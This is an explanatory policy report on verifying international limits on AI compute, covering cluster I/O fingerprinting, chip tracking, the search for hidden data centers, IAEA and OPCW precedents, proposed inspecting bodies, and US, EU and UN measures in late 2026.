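Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves the building without being able to read it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on every cable between a data center and the outside world. For each message, the device calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the messages.

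Later the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The company must send the corresponding messages to a secure facility, where computers check that they match the hashes and that the declared model produced the answers. As with sampling chips, a modest number of checks is enough. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

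To stop the company from smuggling out information, the device rewrites unused parts of each message's address data and evens out the timing. The design needs no processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter sends the company a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so the company can check that they get only hashes.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret training out through the cables, but it would not stop the training itself. Somebody could still walk out with a hard drive or install a hidden transmitter, so inspectors would also have to watch the doors and the building.

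A simpler idea is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could carry text to customers but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. The limit would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the company's code. But Ansari warns that newer training methods need far less communication between chips. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the computers synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

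### Repeating the company's calculations

A stronger test of the company's account is to repeat some of the work. During training, the company would regularly save a snapshot of the model and record which data it used next. Inspectors would pick two consecutive snapshots, repeat the training from the earlier one and check whether they arrive at the later one. For inference, they would rerun a sample of customers' requests on the declared model.

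They could then add up the chips' time. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. For comparison, Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch in which Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model:

16,384 × 54 × 24 = 21.2 million chip-hours

If inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing 97 percent of the time, 2.2 million chip-hours a month would remain unexplained. A cheater would need about ten months to accumulate the chip-hours Meta used in 54 days. If 41 percent went unexplained, as might happen with power readings alone, three weeks would be enough. Inspectors can therefore leave some hours unexplained, as long as the share is too small for a forbidden run.

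The method is not ready. Inspectors would need a computing cluster that both they and the company trusted with the company's models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different runs, so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches that a cheater might exploit. A company might also invent data and code that appear to account for the time its chips spent computing. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

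### Six layers of evidence

Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Security features inside the chips could log their activity, network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure power use for inspectors to compare with calculations they repeat. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues think any layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

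| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Possible immediately, given access | Not a separate layer | Ready now, but labor-intensive |
| Security features in chips | Current chips may not withstand attack by a state | Most revealing, but with severe security problems | On-chip metering needs up to 4 years' development, then about 4 more to spread |
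| Monitoring devices attached to chips | One version could be ready in under two years | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware | Need research; high physical security could take several years |
| Identifying work from power use and similar signals | Difficult against a state, easier with temporary access to code | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain | Ready where operators cooperate, not where they cheat |
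| Whistleblowers and interviews | Likely to be effective | Ready soonest, but effectiveness unclear | Outside the study, which covers hardware |

The three studies largely agree that the simplest methods are ready and that the most informative technical ones are not. They differ most on whistleblowers and interviews, where Baker and colleagues' caution seems wiser. Syrian officials sat in on the OPCW's interviews with weapons workers, and an engineer at a secret state project might also have to speak with government officials present.

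The six layers are also not fully independent, because a government that expelled the inspectors could disconnect the network taps and the power sensors on the same day. Intelligence agencies would still be watching, but they work for governments with their own interests.

### What transfers from the IAEA

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programs. She grouped them by whether the information came from the state, the agency's own fieldwork or other sources, such as the press. She then looked for an equivalent of each tool for AI models and for computing hardware, and judged how complex each equivalent would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who might want it and how soon it could start.

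Many IAEA tools measure nuclear material, so they don't transfer directly. The tools that handle information transfer more easily. Krawec discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers and other public sources | Public database on AI models and hardware | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
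| Voluntary reports from states | Extra disclosures by AI companies | Medium | Companies already publish some information but choose what to include |
| Itemized list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of hardware at a data center | Low | No international body can demand it |

These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would prove. A database of public sources would contain whatever companies chose to announce. The hardware list has the lowest rating, but inspectors need such a list before they can check a sample of chips. The obstacle to compiling it is political, since data center operators normally know what equipment they own.

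Krawec also recommends comparing different kinds of information, as the IAEA does. If a company declares 100,000 chips, for example, its power bills, its suppliers' sales records and the inspectors' count should all be consistent with that number.

### Finding undeclared sites

None of the on-site methods help with a data center that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how small such a site could be before outsiders would struggle to find it. They measured size in H100-equivalents:

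| H100-equivalents | Power needed | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container |

In one test, software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Infrared images can add evidence that a building gives off a lot of heat, but clouds block the view, and many satellites' heat images are too coarse to show a single building clearly.

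Electricity contracts can reveal a large customer that uses the same amount of power day and night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do that too. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

Suppliers' records can show how many chips are unaccounted for, but not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million. That would still be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend focusing on tracking chips rather than searching for buildings.

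A government could also hide chips at sea. Teague and colleagues find that heat from a large underwater data center would be hard to detect in most coastal waters. Its construction would be easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables it would need. Repairs would also be a serious problem, given that Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues consider a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building a more likely hiding place.

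A body without access could combine these clues into a short list of suspicious buildings, such as a warehouse with unusually large chillers, a constant 10-megawatt load and an owner linked to missing chips. Inspectors would still have to go inside to learn whether the chips were there, how many there were and what they were being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when a government is actively hiding sites, outsiders can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

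### Protecting models and trade secrets

Companies have good reason to fear inspections. A finished model consists mostly of its weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training. Inspectors might also learn a company's training methods or see its customers' data.

Monitoring equipment could be used to steal AI models. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have recovered the structure and weights of models from physical signals, such as the magnetic fields around chips. A probe that inspectors installed to recognize training might therefore collect far more information than they needed. One remedy is to record less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their method worked almost as well with only one in 256 measurements. Somebody would still have to test whether such a coarse recording is safe.

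Hashes would also limit what inspectors learn, because the messages themselves would go only to the secure facility. Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips could run the inspectors' tests in a protected area that accepts only code both sides have approved. But Ansari reports that Nvidia's version of this feature did not yet work across several chips, and the largest models need thousands. During in-person visits, hosts could follow the OPCW's managed access practice and cover screens or equipment unrelated to the inspection.

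These measures could make theft much harder, but inspectors would then depend on computers they can't fully examine. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. Baker and colleagues would reduce the conflict by monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt universities and small companies.

### Limits that go out of date

An agreement that limits the size of training runs also has to account for better methods, which keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari cites an analysis that calls this threshold "structurally obsolete" because developers can now make freely downloadable models that reason well with a fraction of the computing earlier models needed.

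Companies can also get around a limit on training computing without a scientific breakthrough. Ansari describes a developer that trains a large model but never releases it, then uses its answers to train a smaller model that falls below the limit. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it. A company can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time when it responds, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

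States could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to find smaller sites. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year. A project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. By the third year, the site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other forms of monitoring do. Inspectors in a declared building are less affected, because they can monitor each chip however low the limit is.

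Ansari proposes supplementing limits on computing with tests of what models can do. These tests would catch a small but dangerous model if its developer submitted it. Inspectors would still need to monitor computing to find developers who didn't submit their models, because large training runs leave physical traces such as heavy power use.

### Visits compared with the speed of software

The IAEA's roughly 3,000 verification activities a year cover more than 1,300 facilities, according to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden. That is an average of 2.3 per facility, or one every five months, though inspectors normally visit the most sensitive sites much more often. If inspectors came to a data center at random times at the average rate, their chance of arriving during a 54-day training run would be:

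1 − e^(−2.3 × 54 ÷ 365) = 29 percent

Even then, the operator could pause the run while inspectors were in the building. In Kimpson's experiment, the chip switched between inference and training in episodes as short as five seconds.

Intact seals let nuclear inspectors leave months between some visits. An intact seal on a server cabinet shows that the chips are still there, but not what they were used for. A data center inspectorate would therefore need continuous sensor readings and traffic records. Its inspectors would visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment and to investigate alarms.

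How quickly inspectors would have to respond depends on what the agreement forbids. Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, writes that a dangerous change might take months, but some important changes could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors could help people keep up, though nobody knows how well that would work. Inspectors could investigate an alarm in time if a violation took months, but if it took minutes, they would arrive too late unless the chips could stop automatically. Ansari thinks such off-switches still need research, and expects many governments to refuse to let outsiders shut down their computers.

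## Proposals for an international AI monitoring body

Traffic recorders, power sensors and inspectors would need an organization to run them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to create one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an agency that would develop in phases and inspect data centers only in the last one. The United States and China could instead inspect each other directly, or the UN could appoint a panel with no right to enter any site.

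| | US-Chinese treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Phased agency (Belfield) | Direct US-Chinese checks | Panel without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding act** | Treaty open to all states | Agreements among safety institutes and at AI summits | Treaty between the two | UN resolution |
| **Members** | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China | Probably US allies, without China | Two | Individual experts |
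| **Voting rule** | Consensus, with a veto for each council member | Not specified | Both must agree | Depends on the UN body that creates it |
| **Inspection rights** | Entry to all declared sites | Audits of the largest data centers, in the last phase | Each enters the other's declared sites | None |
| **Funding** | Dues from council members | Not specified | National budgets | UN budget |
| **Answer to refusal** | Sanctions, then disruption | No more advanced chips | Refuse in return, or leave | Publish the refusal |

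### A treaty run by the United States and China

The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it treats as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need prior approval.

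Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a facility that their government had declared. At full speed, 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in about a week:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second) = about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Small groups of chips outside the system would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. They would therefore be too slow for most cheating, at least until better training methods reduced the number of operations a dangerous model needs.

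Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips, move them to declared sites and submit a register with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the declared sites.

A permanent Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would appoint the body's director, adopt its budget and approve challenge inspections. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

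Giving two governments this much control is realistic, because an agreement that left out either one would not restrain the leading developers, and neither is likely to join an organization in which other states could outvote it. The treaty would not need annual renewal, and if the two governments disagreed, the existing limits and the duty to admit inspectors would remain in force. In an emergency, the director could immediately tighten the limits for thirty days. The change would then lapse unless the council agreed to keep it.

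The vetoes are also the design's main weakness. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no state has a veto on the Board. An OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, whereas Article III of the draft requires the proposed council to approve one by consensus. On that wording, China and the United States could each block a challenge inspection on its own territory. The veto would do the most damage at undeclared sites, where inspectors would not already be present. Either government could also block the budget, which might close the body almost as effectively as Russia closed the North Korea panel.

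If a state broke the rules, the other members could impose sanctions and eventually use other means to disrupt its AI development. The commentary on the draft says gathering chips in a few places makes them easier to watch and disable. That may deter cheating once the system is running, but it also gives governments a reason not to join.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

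### An agency that leaves inspections until last

Belfield's International AI Agency would have two jobs, like the IAEA. It would help countries benefit from advanced AI and check that developers followed common safety rules. He sets out five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes share data, staff and methods.
3. Governments agree on common rules at international AI summits.
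4. The agency monitors compliance, first by comparing companies' publications with the rules and later through remote checks on their chips.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centers, perhaps examining randomly chosen chips for tampering.

This order lets governments cooperate before they have to open their most sensitive buildings. Each phase would also be useful even if the next one never happened. Institutes that had agreed on how to test a model, for example, would already have a draft of the agency's rules.

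The plan also includes a penalty that requires no Security Council vote. Under a companion treaty, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that followed the agency's rules. According to Belfield, many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Countries also could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

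The threat would be least effective against China, which has been under American chip controls since 2022 and makes chips of its own. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the export controls, and American and allied fears of espionage. Such an agency could reassure America's allies about American data centers, but it could not inform the United States about Chinese developers or China about American ones. Belfield replies that the companion treaty would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips.

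Critics of the comparison with the IAEA argue that states do not agree on the dangers of AI, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that tests of new models will produce evidence about the dangers, that training takes enormous physical facilities, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favorable. His second answer depends on the largest training runs continuing to need huge data centers. He accepts that the case for the proposed agency would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could easily spread training over many sites.

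A less intrusive version would inspect governments instead of companies. Belfield describes a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organization that would certify whether each country regulated AI adequately, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation regulators. That would reduce the risk to trade secrets, but each power would have to trust the other's regulator.

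### Direct checks between the two powers

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their main nuclear arms treaties themselves. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed agreements for years, and the first treaties, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other intelligence. Later treaties let each side inspect the other's bases. Scher and colleagues note that START I, a 1991 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

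The same approach would suit two powers that don't trust an international organization. Each would rely on its own inspectors and could choose its own equipment, subject to the other's security checks. If one side refused a visit, the other could refuse one in return without waiting for an international body to vote. Each country would also reveal its secrets to fewer foreigners.

Scher and colleagues include direct checks in their treaty. For any training run between the two thresholds, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Either side could refuse or demand changes. The technical body would also get supervised access to all the code and data, though inspectors could not take data away.

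An American company would then need permission from a Chinese official for a training run that 16 chips could finish in little more than a week. Arms inspectors could count an adversary's missiles without learning how to build them, but inspectors reading training code might learn a company's methods. They might also reject a run to slow a competitor. If the two governments disagreed about a result, no neutral laboratory or secretariat could settle the question, and other countries would have to rely on what the two governments told them.

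Such arrangements also depend on relations between the two governments. In 2019, the United States left the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, after accusing Russia of violating it.

### A panel without access

The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A panel of this kind assesses research and has no inspectors. The UN could also appoint investigators, like those who traced North Korea's suppliers, to follow smuggled chips and report suspicious data centers.

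Either kind of panel could start quickly and cheaply, because its members don't need permission to read customs records or buy satellite images. If a later treaty created an inspectorate, the panel's reports would give inspectors a list of sites to visit first. Poorer countries, which cannot run their own intelligence programs on AI, would gain the most from a shared account of the facts.

A sanctions panel could not verify a limit on training, because it could not find out what the chips in a building were doing. It would therefore be a poor basis for an agreement that each power would keep only if it knew the other was keeping it too. Scientists who assess published research would have a similar problem with models that developers never release.

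### When the inspected states have vetoes

After Iraq lost a war, the Security Council forced it to accept inspectors, and Iraq had no veto. An AI inspectorate would mainly monitor the United States and China, which could each veto a Council resolution to create it. Either could also demand weaker inspection powers in exchange for letting the resolution pass, as could Russia, Britain and France.

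If the mandate expired each year, either China or the United States could close the inspectorate alone by vetoing its renewal. An open-ended mandate like UNMOVIC's would help, because ending AI inspections would then require a resolution that the other country could veto. Both governments would understand this before they voted, however, and might insist on an expiry date for that reason.

The Council would also have no realistic way to punish either power for turning inspectors away. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or military force, so the accused state could veto both.

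The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could set up an investigative panel, as it did to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, but it cannot order a state to admit inspectors. Like-minded governments could also monitor from outside the UN, as they now do for North Korea, but they would have no right of entry either.

### What a treaty body would still depend on

A treaty organization could avoid the Council's veto by adopting the voting rules of the IAEA or the OPCW, where Russia lost the 2018 vote on attribution. It would still depend on the same two governments for members, money and access.

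The United States and China would first have to ratify an AI treaty, which in the United States normally takes two-thirds of the Senate. Both countries signed the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty but have never ratified it, and it cannot take effect without them. Companies might also lobby against an AI treaty. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets.

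Taiwan would need a separate arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement with the United States under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

An AI monitoring body would need money, and late American and Chinese payments are already straining the IAEA. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first owe the AI body's entire regular budget. A body with more contributors could better withstand a late payment, but it would probably have to give those contributors a say in its decisions.

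Inspectors would need the United States and China to keep letting them in. The IAEA's record provides little evidence about whether either country would, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Both countries accept limited IAEA inspections voluntarily.

The OPCW offers a better precedent. The United States and China both belong to it and admit its inspectors, who watched the United States destroy the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023. But the 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention gives no such right in a challenge inspection. The United States would probably want a similar exception for its AI data centers, and China would then have good reason to demand one too.

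Governments could agree in advance on how to interpret a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest either presuming that a state that refuses has broken the substantive rules or making the refusal itself a breach. Inspectors would then not have to prove what was inside a site they couldn't enter. But a state with an innocent military secret might look guilty, so it would need some way to clear itself, such as managed access.

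Agreement is still possible. Each power might accept inspectors at home to get them into the other's data centers. Baker and colleagues also suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some American export bans. American companies could then sell more chips and China could buy more, which would give both governments something to lose by expelling the inspectors.

### How long it takes to build an inspectorate

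Belfield calls data center inspections a long-term goal and points out that the IAEA agreed on its model rules for comprehensive inspections only thirteen years after its founding. Other bodies have moved both faster and more slowly:

| Body | Founding act | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Founded in 1957 | Model rules for comprehensive inspections in the early 1970s |
| UNSCOM | Resolution of April 1991 | First inspections within about two months |
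| Test ban treaty organization | Treaty of 1996 | Still no right to demand on-site inspections |
| UNMOVIC | Resolution of December 1999 | First inspections in November 2002 |
| OPCW attribution team | Vote of June 2018 | Started work a year later, first entered Syria in February 2025 |

The long delays came more from waiting for governments to consent than from hiring or training inspectors. UNMOVIC had trained inspectors ready while Iraq kept them out. The IAEA was already inspecting before the 1970s, under older and narrower rules. The NPT, which made comprehensive inspections compulsory for most of its members, took effect in 1970, and the model rules followed soon afterward. The thirteen years were therefore mostly the time governments took to accept such inspections, and they might take as long to accept them for AI.

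That would probably be too late. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for thirteen years, the total reduction would be:

3^13 = about 1.6 million

A model that needs 100,000 chips today would then need less than one. The trend may well slow before then, and the draft treaty would restrict research partly to slow it. But even five years of the trend would reduce the 100,000 chips to about 400.

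The draft treaty's 120-day deadline is realistic for a first declaration, since large owners know what chips they have. The declarations might still be false, as Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was. Checking what the chips are doing would take longer, because some of the necessary equipment is not ready.

Governments could shorten the wait by testing equipment and training inspectors before they agree on a treaty. Baker and colleagues think a severe AI incident might lead to quick international cooperation, as the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks did. Governments would then have to use whatever methods were ready.

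### What governments could inspect in late 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it let anyone in? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers in force since 2 August | To documents and models, but not to data centers |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside companies |
| Paris Call | Signed on 9 November | No |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Proposal for a framework within a year | No |

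The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has the strongest existing powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). It can test a model without entering the data center. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies as well.

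The Commission can use these powers on American companies without a treaty or a Security Council vote, because the companies want to sell to Europeans. The law may also reach some models that a developer keeps for its own use (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). It gives the Commission much less leverage over a developer with no business in Europe, or over a secret government project. Martino Lena writes that companies still partly decide what counts as a safe model and when to stop testing, and that the Commission cannot easily see how they decide.

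In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of three bills before Congress. The other two, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organizations to do the checking. None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, were still asking experts for advice on the text when they published an outline on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

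The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would take effect 18 months later. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the computing needed to train a given model would fall about fivefold in that time. The evaluators would also work for the American government, so their findings would do little to reassure China, but the evaluators would gain experience that an international inspectorate could use.

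Other American measures rely more on the companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, President Donald Trump and a group of technology executives signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors could see more than the public does, but the companies would be their clients.

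French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies that signed it agreed to support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to build ways to shut down their models. The text does not give anyone the right to enter a company or a data center. It commits governments only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reports of serious incidents.

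The Dutch government's page lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Even if the declaration had included inspections, it would have covered some of the leading American developers but not the US or Chinese governments, whose consent matters most.

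Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that they could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. A year could be enough to agree on these or to set up a panel. The "credible and independent oversight" he called for could be either a panel or an inspectorate.
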